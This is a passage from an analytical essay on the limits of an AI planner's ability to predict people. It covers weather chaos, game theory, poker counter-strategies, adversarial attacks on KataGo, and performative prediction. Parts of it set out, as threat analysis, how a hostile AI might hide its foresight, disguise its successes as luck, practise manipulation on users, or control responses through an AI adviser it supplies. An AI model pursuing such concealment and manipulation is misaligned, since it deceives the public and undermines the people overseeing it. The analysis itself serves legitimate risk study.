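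The most detailed model is therefore not always the best one for planning. AI Impacts similarly suggests that rules of thumb might predict a person's behaviour better than a simulation of all their neurons, and takes this as a reason to think people are harder to manipulate. But if rules of thumb work better, a machine loses little by being unable to simulate a brain.

Leaving out small processes also makes AI models a poor guide to how predictable the weather is. Selz and Craig started six of them from almost identical states and found that none reproduced the early growth of tiny errors realistically. Some showed no sign of a limit on prediction. Others showed rapid growth, but it came from numerical noise and in some cases depended on the type of processor. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (Chen, Oskarsson and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models designed to produce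 a range of possible forecasts also reproduce this early growth poorly. A planner that relied on such models to judge the value of better measurements could greatly overestimate it.

### Forecasts made with hindsight

Vonich and Hakim challenge the two-week limit. They used GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, to forecast the weather for dates in 2020. They then repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions so that the forecasts more closely matched the weather already recorded for those dates. Across 732 forecasts, this reduced the error at ten days by an average of 86%. In a smaller set fitted to 32 days of recorded weather, the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days.

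The adjustments were about as small as ordinary measurement errors. Vonich and Hakim argue that if tiny errors ruined every forecast within two weeks, no starting conditions should give an accurate forecast for so long. They suggest that errors in small-scale processes may have only a weak effect on large-scale weather systems.

Another possible explanation is that small changes to the starting conditions steered the model along a known path, just as small pushes can steer a chaotic system. When Vonich and Hakim tested the adjusted starting conditions in Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by 21%, compared with 62% in GraphCast. So the adjustments captured some real information about the weather but also compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

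Nobody knows how to find such starting conditions without already knowing the outcome, so the 27.5 days is a better measure of what is possible with hindsight than of what a planner could achieve in advance. People can, however, already use the extra day or so gained from NOAA's new model.

The value of that day depends on what people can do with it. If a town needs three days to evacuate, a more reliable three-day forecast will spare it some unnecessary evacuations, while a slightly better 15-day forecast may change nothing. The town also has to build its sea wall years before anyone can forecast the storms that will hit it.

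## Opponents who hide their aims, randomize and adapt

Unlike a storm, an opponent who wants a plan to fail will look for its weak point and can be unpredictable on purpose. Game theory gives exact limits on what a planner can achieve against such an opponent, and experiments with poker and Go programs show how far real players fall short of perfect play.

### What a game is worth

In the worked example, the right tuned plan yields 100, the wrong one nothing, and the hedged plan 80. Suppose the response comes from an opponent who gains whatever the planner loses. If the opponent tosses a fair coin to choose between A and B, even a far more intelligent planner can do no better than hedge. But if the opponent picks A 90% of the time, a plan tuned to A earns 90 on average.

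A game is zero-sum if one side's gain always equals the other's loss. The value of such a game is the highest average payoff that a player can guarantee whatever the other side does. John von Neumann proved in 1928 that it is also the lowest average to which the other side can hold that player. In the example the value is 80, because the planner can guarantee 80 by hedging and the opponent can keep the planner from averaging more by tossing a coin. In a Nash equilibrium, each player's strategy is a best response to the other's. A player who follows an equilibrium strategy in a zero-sum game always averages at least the value.

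The exploitability of a strategy is how far its payoff falls below the value of the game against the opponent best suited to beat it. The hedged plan has an exploitability of zero. The plan tuned to A has an exploitability of 80, because an opponent who always picks B reduces its payoff to zero. The opponent's habit of picking A 90% of the time has an exploitability of 10.

A planner facing an opponent who randomizes well stays 20 short of the hindsight benchmark, however intelligent the planner is. The opponent needs only a coin and a way to hide the result until the planner has committed. But randomizing limits the planner only to the value of the game, which may still be enough for the planner to win.

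### When acting on a prediction gives it away

Most opponents act on aims rather than at random. Foster and Young show in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that a planner can fail to learn those aims by watching what an opponent does, even when both sides reason perfectly.

Their example is the game of matching pennies. Two players, here called Ann and Ben, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same moment. Ann wins a prize from Ben if the pennies match, and Ben wins one from Ann if they differ. If the prize is always a dollar, the only equilibrium is for both to choose heads half the time. Each player can then predict the odds of the other's next move but not the move itself.

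Now suppose the prizes are an ice cream, a milkshake, a coke and a bag of chips, depending on how the pennies fall, and neither player knows how much the other likes each of them. They play once a day. For ten days Ben has alternated tails and heads, starting with tails, so Ann expects tails on day eleven and plays tails to match. But if Ben is good at predicting Ann, he foresees this and plays heads, which makes Ann's prediction wrong.

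Both players can predict well only if at least one of them is about to randomize and the other knows the odds. A perfectly rational player randomizes only when both options look exactly equally good. For Ben, that happens only if his forecast gives Ann's moves exactly the right odds, given how much he values each of the four prizes. If those values can fall anywhere within some range, the probability of this is zero. So neither player randomizes, and at least one of them predicts badly.

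This simple version assumes that the players think only about the current day, but Foster and Young proved that the problem remains when players plan ahead. Their theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium requires both players to randomize over all their options. Before play begins, each payoff shifts by a small random amount known only to the player who receives it. With probability one, at least one player's forecasts of the other's odds of choosing each option never become accurate, even on average over time. This holds whatever the players initially believe and however they learn from past moves.

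The theorem depends on three assumptions that a contest between a machine and people might not meet:

- Both players are exactly rational, so they always take the better option, however slight its advantage. Players who ignored tiny differences could randomize when two options were nearly equal, and the proof would no longer work.
- Each player's payoffs are private.
- The players learn about each other only from the moves they observe. A planner that could read an opponent's messages or question an aide would have another source of information.

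Even where it applies, the theorem supports optimists less than it seems to. It shows that someone fails to predict, but the machine might still predict people well while they misjudge it. Foster and Young also point out that an outside observer may find regular averages in the players' behaviour. And a player who can't predict may not lose much, because in matching pennies anyone can secure almost the full value of the game by tossing a coin.

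### Beliefs with a grain of truth

In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer had reached a more hopeful conclusion. They showed that players who start with beliefs about one another's strategies, and update them by the rules of probability, will learn to predict each other if each player's initial beliefs give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is actually using. They called this condition a "grain of truth".

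John Nachbar, another economist, doubted that players could usually meet this condition. Suppose Ann and Ben each believe that the other plays heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Each day their beliefs make one option look slightly better, so they choose it with certainty. Ann therefore plays heads for sure on some days and tails for sure on others, a strategy Ben hadn't considered possible, and Ben does the same to Ann's surprise. Widening their beliefs doesn't easily solve this, because it leads to new best responses, which the other player may not have considered either.

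Jan Leike and colleagues found a set of beliefs that avoids the problem in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016). If two programs try to predict each other by simulation, each has to simulate the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes. The paper instead lets all the players consult the same "reflective oracle", an imaginary device that answers questions about what any program is likely to do, including programs that consult the oracle themselves. Suppose a program asks whether it is more likely to choose heads and then does the opposite of what the answer implies. A definite yes or no would be false, so the oracle answers at random. The program then chooses heads half the time, and neither answer is wrong. The players can therefore consider every strategy that a computer could carry out, as well as the best responses to their own beliefs.

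In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) note that the 2016 paper didn't fully prove Kalai and Lehrer's original case, and they supply the missing proof. They also explain why Foster and Young's theorem doesn't rule out this result. Payoffs in their construction can't vary by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can make two options exactly equal in value, so rational players can randomize.

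An ordinary computer can only approximate such an oracle, and can't tell how close its approximation is. Wyeth and colleagues also find it hard to justify assuming that all players share the same oracle, though they suggest that the assumption might suit members of a common culture. It would be much less natural for a machine and the people resisting it.

Even if pessimists could assume all this, they would gain little. In matching pennies, players of this kind who care mostly about the near future end up choosing heads about half the time. Each has learned to predict the other, but only about as well as anyone can predict a coin toss. A planner can earn more than the value of the game only if its opponent makes mistakes.

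### How badly people randomize

People do make such mistakes. In the 1950s David Hagelbarger, an engineer at Bell Labs, built a machine that played matching pennies by looking for simple patterns in a visitor's earlier choices. It won about 53% of nearly 9,800 rounds. Professionals do better, though not perfectly. In 2001 the economists Mark Walker and John Wooders reported that tennis players in major matches won points about equally often when serving to the left and to the right, as equilibrium play requires, but switched sides too often for their serves to be random.

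How much a planner gains from such habits depends on the game. A planner who predicts correctly 53% of the time profits steadily in matching pennies, but the same accuracy is worth nothing in the worked example, where a tuned plan beats the hedge only if the planner is right more than 80% of the time. A modern machine could surely find more patterns than Hagelbarger's did, but it would have to find far more to justify giving up a good hedge.

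People who know they are facing a strong predictor can also choose by rolling dice. They lose little by doing this in matching pennies, where heads and tails are equally good. It is harder in politics and war, where one option is often better for other reasons. A government that sends its army to a randomly chosen border will sometimes leave its capital undefended, and it may struggle to explain this to voters. People are therefore most predictable when they have strong reasons to prefer one response. If they don't randomize at all, a planner may not need to find flaws in how people randomize.

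### Insuring against a wrong model

Exploiting an opponent's habit is risky because the habit may be a trick. Suppose the opponent picks A 90% of the time for five rounds, and the planner uses the plan tuned to A. The planner averages 10 more per round than it would by hedging, or 50 in total. If the opponent then switches to B for one round, the planner loses 80 compared with hedging, which leaves it 30 worse off overall. If the last round matters much more than the others, the opponent can keep up the act for far longer and still come out ahead.

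The planner could compromise by using the tuned plan a random quarter of the time and hedging otherwise. It would then average 82.5 against the habit, and its exploitability would be 20. In this example, every extra point it earns from the habit adds eight points of exploitability, a much worse trade-off than in poker.

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, studied two-player Texas hold'em with fixed bet sizes. They measured winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand, a scale on which a player who always folds loses 750. They built a model of each of seven poker programs, typically from five million observed hands, and computed an approximate best response to each model.

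Johanson and colleagues also computed restricted Nash responses, which are the best strategies against an imaginary opponent that follows the model with probability *p* and otherwise plays in whatever way hurts the planner most. The result is an equilibrium strategy when *p* is 0 and a best response to the model when *p* is 1. They proved that no strategy with the same or lower exploitability does better against the model, so varying *p* gives the best available tradeoffs between exploiting an opponent and being exploited. For the matches below, they set *p* so that each restricted response had an exploitability of about 100.

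| Opponent | Winnings of a near-equilibrium strategy | Winnings of the best response to this opponent's model | Winnings of the restricted response |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | 36 | 137 | 85 |
| A60 | 93 | 2,170 | 582 |
| A80 | 41 | 1,048 | 293 |
| S2298 | 17 | 33 | 31 |

The best responses earned the most against their intended targets but usually did badly against other opponents. The best response to PsOpti4 lost an average of 129 per hand across eight opponents, including PsOpti4 itself, while the restricted response to PsOpti4 won an average of 43. Even A60, a very weak program, beat all six best responses that Johanson and colleagues had built for other opponents.

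Even a slightly wrong model of the opponent could reduce winnings substantially. Two of the programs, S1239 and S1399, differed only in how long the same algorithm had run. The best response to S1399 won 75 against S1239, about 30% less than the best response to S1239 won. For the restricted responses, the same mistake reduced winnings by only about 5%, from 111 to 105.

Hedging against a wrong model also sacrificed little. When Johanson and colleagues lowered *p* slightly below 1, exploitability fell dramatically while winnings against the model fell only slightly, much as the cargo loader in Bertsimas and Sim's example gained a lot of protection for little lost value. This supports the pessimists, since a planner could exploit people's habits without relying entirely on them. But the near-equilibrium strategy, which used no opponent model, averaged 56 across the eight opponents, while the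 restricted responses averaged between 43 and 78. Modelling an opponent helped a lot only if the planner knew which opponent it was facing.

### What more data on the opponent changes

Two years later, *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies* (Johanson and Bowling, 2009) tested how much data the method needs. The opponent was a program that played too aggressively but was otherwise close to equilibrium. With fewer than 100,000 observed games, relying more on the model of the opponent made the restricted responses both easier to exploit and less profitable. Even with a million games, the responses that relied most on the model did better against the model but worse against the real opponent, because they exploited quirks of the model that the opponent didn't share.

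Johanson and Bowling fixed this by setting the level of trust in the model separately for each situation in the game. In one version, trust is zero in situations where the planner has never seen the opponent act, and it rises to a maximum after ten observations. With only 100 or 1,000 observed games, this gained very little but added little risk. With more data the gains grew, and the strategies no longer did worse as trust increased.

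However, more data can't raise winnings beyond the opponent's exploitability. In the simplified version of poker that Johanson and Bowling used, even perfect knowledge of this opponent was worth at most 28 thousandths of a bet per game. A planner gains much more from studying a careless opponent than a careful one.

The kind of data also matters. A million games in which the opponent played against itself were useless to the original method, because many situations never came up. The most useful data came from games against a program that never folded and chose at random between calling and raising, which forced the opponent into unusual positions. To get similar data about governments, an AI would have to provoke them. Besides the usual drawbacks of experimenting, this could reveal its plans.

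### How weak players beat superhuman Go programs

A planner also has to consider how easily opponents can exploit it, and even a very skilled planner may be easy to exploit. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) attacked KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. They trained an adversary through repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. The adversary could see which moves KataGo's neural network favoured in any position, but not the network's internal settings.

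The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead on points. It won 99.9% of games, but only when KataGo played without looking ahead, and a simple rule about when to pass stopped it completely. Wang and colleagues then trained a second adversary against the corrected program. It got KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then captured it. Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

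This adversary won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best human players. When KataGo examined ten million positions per move, about 2,400 times as many, the adversary still won 72% of 50 games. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game and often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring.

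The adversary loses to human amateurs, but people can copy its strategy. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from game records and, without help from a computer, won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, an advantage with which a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

The trick let a much weaker player give KataGo a far bigger head start than Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, needed from it to win with ordinary Go. Shin beat KataGo two games to one in July 2026, as the Korean journalist 강 (2026) reported in *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승*. He had a two-stone head start, and KataGo had only 20 seconds per move, according to the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报 in *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026).

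### What the defences achieved

In December 2022 KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training. By May 2023 the original adversary could not win any of 50 games against it, even when KataGo looked only a few moves ahead. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further, and it won 47% of games against the defended program, which was searching 4,096 positions per move, by using a slightly different form of the same trick.

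In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested this defence again after more training, along with two others. In one, they put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary learned a new attack and KataGo learned to stop it. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a different type of neural network, in case the weakness came from KataGo's design. They trained fresh adversaries against each defence. The table shows how often attacks succeeded, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, the research group FAR.AI's summary of the work.

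| Program under attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo in 2022, undefended | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo trained on ring positions, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
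| New program with a different type of network | 65,536 | 78% |

The attackers differ from row to row, so the figures don't rank the defences exactly. All the defences made attacks harder, and KataGo quickly learned to stop any attack that stayed the same. But it didn't learn the general idea that a ring of stones can be captured, which people can easily teach to beginners. After nine rounds of defence, one new adversary, trained with less than 5% as much computation as the defended program, won 81% of games when that program searched 512 positions per move. It won only 4% when the program searched 4,096, so extra search did protect against some attacks.

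Tseng and colleagues also found a new weakness, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then can't recapture because of a rule against repeating positions. They suspect the underlying problem is self-play, which is how all these programs learn. A program that practises only against itself may never encounter the strange positions that a different opponent would create.

Ke Jie, a former Go world champion, said in a livestream in August 2026 that people can beat the strongest Go programs by pretending to play very badly, even after giving them a nine-stone head start, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026). His remark is weaker evidence than the controlled tests.

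### How far the lesson from Go extends

The Go results weaken Yudkowsky and Soares's argument from Stockfish that anyone can predict the stronger player will win. Before 2022, almost anyone would have predicted that KataGo would beat an opponent that loses to amateurs. KataGo also hedges and replans every turn, as Stockfish does. But it could prepare only for dangers its network recognized, so it had the same problem as a planner whose list of possible models leaves out the true one.

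This doesn't show that a more general planner would have equally bad weaknesses. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable. KataGo was also frozen during the attacks, so it could lose to the same trick repeatedly without learning from it. A planner that reviewed its defeats might learn to counter the trick after one or two losses, and one that could reason in words might understand a warning about rings of stones as easily as a beginner does. Tseng and colleagues suggest defences that update during an attack.

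The attackers' main advantage was that they could practise against an exact copy of their target. In a conflict between people and an AI, the AI's builders would have copies of it and could search for its weaknesses in advance. The AI wouldn't have a copy of a cabinet or a general staff, but it might practise on the many ordinary people who talk to it, since some human weaknesses are widely shared. The people it tricked could warn others, though, so it would risk exposing its methods before it needed them.

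## People who respond to the prediction itself

People can change what they do because they have heard a prediction or seen someone act on it, even if, unlike an opponent, they don't want the plan to fail. Social scientists call such responses reflexive, and they can make a prediction come true or turn out false. Depositors who hear that a bank is about to fail may withdraw their savings and cause the failure. Drivers who hear that a bridge will be jammed may take another route and leave it clear.

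Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, traces the difference to two types of people. "Trackers" do what they expect most others to do, as in a bank run. "Hermits" do the opposite, like drivers who avoid a road they expect to be busy.

In the worked example, the chance of response A was fixed. Suppose instead that it is 95% while the plan is hidden but falls to 70% once people see a plan tuned to A. The tuned plan then averages only 70, so the planner should hedge. People's reactions can also help the planner. If seeing the plan raises the chance of A to 99%, the tuned plan does even better than it would have at 95%.

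### The forecast that comes true

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic theory and statistics alone could never forecast the economy. As *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarizes his reasoning, any forecast published with enough authority would change what people did, and so change the outcome. If Morgenstern was right, greater intelligence wouldn't help, because a better forecast would only attract more attention.

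In *The Predictability of Social Events*, Grunberg and Modigliani (1954) distinguished private predictions, which affect nobody, from public ones, and asked whether a forecaster could allow for the public's reaction in advance. Herbert Simon asked the same question about election forecasts. All three concluded that at least one possible public forecast will come true if the outcome stays within fixed limits and varies continuously with the forecast, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump.

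The proof is short when the forecast is a single percentage. If the forecast is 0%, the outcome can't be lower, and if it is 100%, the outcome can't be higher. So as the forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the outcome minus the forecast starts at zero or above and ends at zero or below. Since this difference never jumps, it must equal zero somewhere, and the forecast at that point comes true.

Finding that forecast is a separate problem. Suppose the number of cars that cross a bridge each minute is

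60 + *b* × (the forecast number of cars)

but never less than zero. If *b* is −0.5, a forecast of 40 comes true, because 60 − 20 = 40. If *b* is −1.5, drivers react three times as strongly, and the forecast that comes true is 24. Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know *b*, starts with a forecast of 30, and each day simply publishes the previous day's traffic as the new forecast.

| Day | Forecast if *b* = −0.5 | Cars if *b* = −0.5 | Forecast if *b* = −1.5 | Cars if *b* = −1.5 |
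|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 45 | 30 | 15 |
| 2 | 45 | 37.5 | 15 | 37.5 |
| 3 | 37.5 | 41.3 | 37.5 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 41.3 | 39.4 | 3.75 | 54.4 |
| 5 | 39.4 | 40.3 | 54.4 | 0 |

The forecasts approach 40 with the weaker reaction, but with the stronger one, each correction overshoots by more than the last until the forecast swings between 0 and 60 forever.

A planner that knows *b* can publish 24 on the first day. A planner that knows only that the relationship is a straight line can work out *b* from the first two days, since cutting the forecast by 15 brought 22.5 more cars. Even a planner that never estimates *b* can get close to 24 by moving its forecast only halfway toward the latest outcome each day, which gives forecasts of 30, 22.5, 24.4 and 23.9. So when the response rule is fixed, not knowing it is ordinary model uncertainty, and the pessimists are right that a more intelligent planner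 would have less of it.

When people copy one another, more than one forecast may come true. For example, 5% of depositors might withdraw their money if everyone expects 5% to, and 90% might if everyone expects 90%. Palacio-Vera finds that if everyone is a tracker and fully believes the forecaster, a correct public forecast can exist even when a correct private one does not. The forecaster can then choose which forecast to make true, as long as people keep believing it.

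### What the forecaster has to know

Palacio-Vera points out that Grunberg and Modigliani's forecaster has to know a lot, including how far people will believe the forecast. Suppose *b* is −1.5 when every driver believes the forecast, but half the drivers now ignore it. The effect is then half as strong, so a forecast of 24 brings 42 cars, and the correct forecast is about 34. So the forecaster may never find a correct public forecast, even where one exists.

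Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, extended the question to a whole economy under uncertainty. Even in an otherwise well-behaved economy, a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

The philosopher Michael Scriven described a simpler failure in an essay on predicting human choices, *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965). Imagine a candidate with 52% support in a two-way race. If a forecast shows the candidate winning, four points' worth of supporters switch to the underdog, and the candidate gets 48%. If it doesn't, they stay and the candidate gets 52%. Every forecast is wrong, because the response jumps at 50%. (If the candidate started with 56%, a forecast of 52% would come true.)

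A jump in support for the predicted leader wouldn't cause this problem. If a forecast of victory raised the candidate's support from 52% to 56%, the forecaster could publish 56% and be right. The survey experiment in *How are Voters Influenced by Opinion Polls* found that people were more likely to vote for a party when they learned it was gaining in the polls, and found no sympathy vote for parties that were losing. But published studies disagree about how strong both effects are, as Lammers, Bukowski and colleagues note in *Disentangling the Factors Behind Shifting Voting Intentions*.

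The underdog example is also less damaging to a planner than to a pollster. A published forecast of 50% would be off by only two points, and someone who knew the rule and cared only about who won could decide the winner by choosing which forecast to publish.

### People who work out the prediction for themselves

Scriven's main argument concerns people who want to prove a prediction wrong, whether out of hostility to the predictor or just because they dislike being predictable. Suppose a predictor tries to infer from some information whether such a person will choose A or B. The person has the same information and enough time to draw every conclusion the predictor could. If the information implied that the person would choose A, the person would work this out and choose B. So the information cannot imply a correct prediction.

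The person reconstructs the prediction without being told, so keeping it secret doesn't help. The predictor also gains nothing by expecting a reversal and predicting B, because the person reconstructs the final prediction, however many reversals came before it. The argument doesn't rely on chance or special human freedom. Scriven noted that a programmer could easily give a computer the same contrary motive.

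The argument applies only if the person cares more about surprising the predictor than about the difference between the options. Someone who would pay $1,000 to prove a predictor wrong will still take a job that pays $10,000 more than the alternative, and the predictor can count on that. The argument therefore covers bluffing in poker and moving troops, but not most of what people do every day.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied a year later, in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability*, that Scriven had tacitly assumed both sides can finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out what the person will do, which includes working out how the person will reconstruct the prediction. The person has to work out what the predictor will conclude, so the more calculation either side does, the more the other needs.

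Suppose each side can finish only by doing more calculation than the other. If the predictor can do more, it finishes and the person runs out of time, so the prediction is correct. If the person can do more, the predictor can't finish and has to guess. Lewis and Richardson accept that for any predictor there could be a person who defeats it, but they deny that Scriven has shown there could be a person whom no predictor could predict.

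Their reply makes the outcome of Scriven's puzzle depend on which side has enough computing power to finish its calculation. A machine far more intelligent than people would presumably be that side. People could still toss a coin, which takes no calculation, but they would then be relying on chance rather than on Scriven's argument.

### Forecasts that actions give away

A forecaster who only wants to be right can keep a forecast private if publishing it would make it false, but a planner has to act, and its actions can reveal what it expects. Scriven gives the example of an insurance agent who looks at a driver's record and refuses to cover collisions. The driver realizes that the agent expects another accident, drives more carefully, and doesn't have one.

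People may respond to a prediction even if they don't know what it is. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) describes a bank that charges a borrower a higher interest rate because it predicts that the borrower is likely to default. The higher rate makes the loan harder to repay, so the borrower becomes more likely to default.

Scriven concluded that anyone with secret information that predicts an opponent well should save it until the gain from using it is very large. In the worked example, knowing the response in advance is worth 20 more than hedging. If each use of this knowledge carries a 25% chance that people notice and change their habits, the planner can expect to use it about four times, for a total gain of 80. If a later decision is worth ten times as much, the planner does better to wait and gain 200 from a single use.

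Until then it has to hedge as if it knew no more than its rivals, losing 20 each time. So even a planner with perfect foresight may have to accept the robustness penalty for a while to keep that foresight secret. This matters less if people can't notice the foresight, or if the planner can disguise its successes as luck.

### Why a good forecasting record can mislead

A planner who tries to learn people's responses from past data can be misled. The economist Robert Lucas explained why in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), which made the problem famous as the "Lucas critique". Governments compared policies using statistical models of the economy that treated the relationships in past data as fixed. But those relationships came from decisions people had made while expecting certain policies, so a new policy could change the relationships.

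One of his examples is the apparent tradeoff between inflation and output. When the price of its product rises, a business can't immediately tell whether demand for that product has grown or all prices are rising, so it produces somewhat more when inflation is higher than expected. Suppose each percentage point of unexpected inflation raises output by 0.5%, and people have come to expect inflation of 2%. In a year when inflation is 5%, output is 1.5% above its trend. An economist looking at the data could conclude that permanent inflation of 5% would permanently raise output by 1.5%. If a government tried this, people would come to expect 5% inflation and output would return to its trend.

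Expectations can also change how strongly people respond to the same policy. Lucas estimated that a tax credit that typically lasts a year and returns after a gap of about five years could have roughly 4.5 times the effect on business investment of an identical credit that businesses expect to be permanent. The temporary credit has a larger effect because it gives businesses a reason to invest before it ends.

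Lucas accepted that the models forecast well in the short term. Forecasters kept adjusting them to fit recent data, which worked as long as policy changed little. But this success is almost no evidence of what would happen under a very different policy.

Lucas thought that perhaps no conceivable statistical model could forecast the effects of arbitrary, unannounced policies. He was more hopeful about policies that follow a rule which the public knows and understands, because people's expectations then match the forecaster's. He concluded that policymakers who want to forecast how citizens will respond have to tell them their plans. A planner with hostile aims can make people's responses easier to forecast by acting openly, but then they can organize against it. Acting secretly makes it harder to forecast what they will do when they find out.

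The Lucas critique is weaker against a planner that understands why people behave as they do. Lucas's theory of inflation, for example, predicts that the tradeoff between inflation and unemployment will disappear when policymakers try to exploit it, and explains why. A more intelligent planner should be better at finding such theories, so part of the problem is still model uncertainty. But data from the old policy may not show which theory is right.

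### When replanning settles down

Perdomo and colleagues brought these questions into machine learning. They call a prediction "performative" if it influences the outcome it is meant to predict. In their framework, each predictive model an organization uses produces its own pattern of data. The organization then retrains by fitting a new model to the data the last one produced. Correcting the bridge forecast every day is a special case of this process.

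They proved that retraining settles on a single model if

ε < γ/β

Here ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model. The number γ measures how sharply the model's error rises as its settings move away from the best ones, and β measures how quickly the slope of that error changes as the data change. For the bridge forecast, with errors measured by their squares, γ and β are equal and ε is the size of *b*, so the condition holds when *b* is between −1 and 1. This is why correction works at −0.5 and can fail at −1.5. When the condition holds, each round multiplies the distance from the final model by at most εβ/γ. At *b* = −0.5, the distance halves every day.

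The model that retraining settles on is "performatively stable", meaning that no other model better fits the data that results from using it. But it may not be the best model to use. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same arithmetic works for a shop that predicts purchases. Suppose one type of customer would buy 70% of the time and another 30%, but every 10 points the forecast is above or below 50% moves the real chance 2 points in the same direction.

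For the keener customers, the stable forecast is 75%, because publishing it raises their actual chance of buying to 75%. A forecast of about 83% is too high, since these customers then buy only 77% of the time, but its average squared error is slightly smaller (0.183 instead of 0.188) because it makes them more predictable. The forecast for the other customers is the mirror image. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner distinguish learning, which fits a model to people as they are, from steering, which moves people toward behaviour that suits the model.

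This matters for the pessimists' third premise, that replanning corrects the errors that remain. A planner at a stable point sees no errors worth correcting, even if a much better policy exists, because its data come only from people responding to its current policy. Perdomo and colleagues proved that under certain conditions the distance between a stable model and the best one is at most proportional to ε, so the two are close when people respond weakly. When people respond strongly, the planner has to experiment with other policies or know enough about people to predict the results.

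Finding even a stable model can be very hard once people respond too strongly to the prediction. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) shows that, just past the threshold, the general problem is as hard as finding Nash equilibria in games that need not be zero-sum, a problem with no known efficient method. It also proves that a planner that learns only by retraining can need a number of rounds that grows exponentially with the size of the problem. The second result holds however fast the planner thinks, but it concerns the worst case, and a planner that already knew the response rule wouldn't need to discover it by retraining.

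Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, found a way around this difficulty. The planner runs a standard learning algorithm and picks at random among the models it produces along the way. With enough rounds, no fixed model would have done noticeably better on the data that the mixture produces. This holds however people respond to the predictions, even if a small change in a prediction causes a jump in the response. Such a jump occurred in Wisconsin's public schools, where students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cutoff were much more likely to graduate than those just above it, as one would expect if schools give extra help to students below the cutoff.

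A stable forecast can still be inaccurate, however. Suppose an outcome is 1 whenever the forecast is at or below one half, and 0 whenever it is above. Ordinary retraining alternates between forecasts of 0 and 1 and is completely wrong every time. A stable mixture picks at random between a forecast of one half and one very slightly higher. Each outcome is then equally likely, and every forecast is wrong by about a half. Yet a planner that knew the rule could get whichever outcome it wanted by choosing the forecast, so, as in chaotic systems, an outcome that can't be predicted accurately may still be controllable.

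### A response rule that keeps changing

Perdomo and colleagues assume that deploying the same model at two different times produces the same pattern of data. The results on learning to control a system rely on a similar assumption. The assumption often fails because people remember what happened last time. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to responses that depend on the whole history of past models, but it still guarantees only stability.

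The bridge forecast shows how success can cause the change. Suppose 20% of drivers follow the forecast and *b* is −0.5. Daily correction works well, drivers come to trust the forecast, and eventually 60% of them follow it. If the new followers react as the first ones did, *b* is now −1.5, and the same daily correction makes the forecast swing wildly. This could happen after years of accurate forecasts.

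If the rule changes slowly, the planner can keep re-estimating it. Suppose the planner publishes a prediction of 24 cars because *b* was −1.5 yesterday. If *b* has moved to −1.4, it will see 26.4 cars, which is a small error. If *b* has jumped to −2, it will see only 12. Big interventions are the most likely to cause big jumps, so the planner's data are least reliable when the stakes are highest.

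Testing a plan on a few people first may not show how it will work once everyone responds to it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, uses the example of a route that is fastest until too many drivers hear about it. If a navigation company tries the advice on a hundred drivers, the road stays clear and the test succeeds, but the road jams when the company advises everyone. Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026), in *Performative Learning Theory*, treat this as the worst case, in which predictions come true in the sample but fail in the wider population. They also prove a tradeoff between changing the world through predictions and learning from it.

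A planner could respond by modelling how the rule changes. It might learn how quickly drivers come to trust an accurate forecast. If that pattern is stable, the problem is again ordinary model uncertainty, but people who notice the pattern may change it. Scriven suggested that people who want to avoid prediction may keep behaving according to new laws, each of which an observer can explain only after the event. The planner also has less evidence for each further level of modelling. A country's records may contain millions of price changes but only a handful of changes in how its government manages inflation. A very intelligent planner might learn more from that handful than people can, though nobody knows how much more.

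People's own use of AI could also change how they respond to predictions. Scriven expected people who wanted to avoid being predicted to use computers and to hire observers to study their behaviour. In Lewis and Richardson's terms, a person with a capable AI adviser is no longer certain to lose the contest of calculation against the predictor. The adviser could work out what a plan assumes about that person and suggest a response the planner hadn't prepared for.

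If millions of people relied on the same adviser, though, they would tend to respond in similar ways. The planner could no longer count on individual surprises to cancel out, and an update to the adviser could change their behaviour overnight. But a planner with a copy of the adviser could practise against it, as the attackers did with KataGo, and might find people easier to predict than before. A planner that supplied the advice would also have some control over the response.

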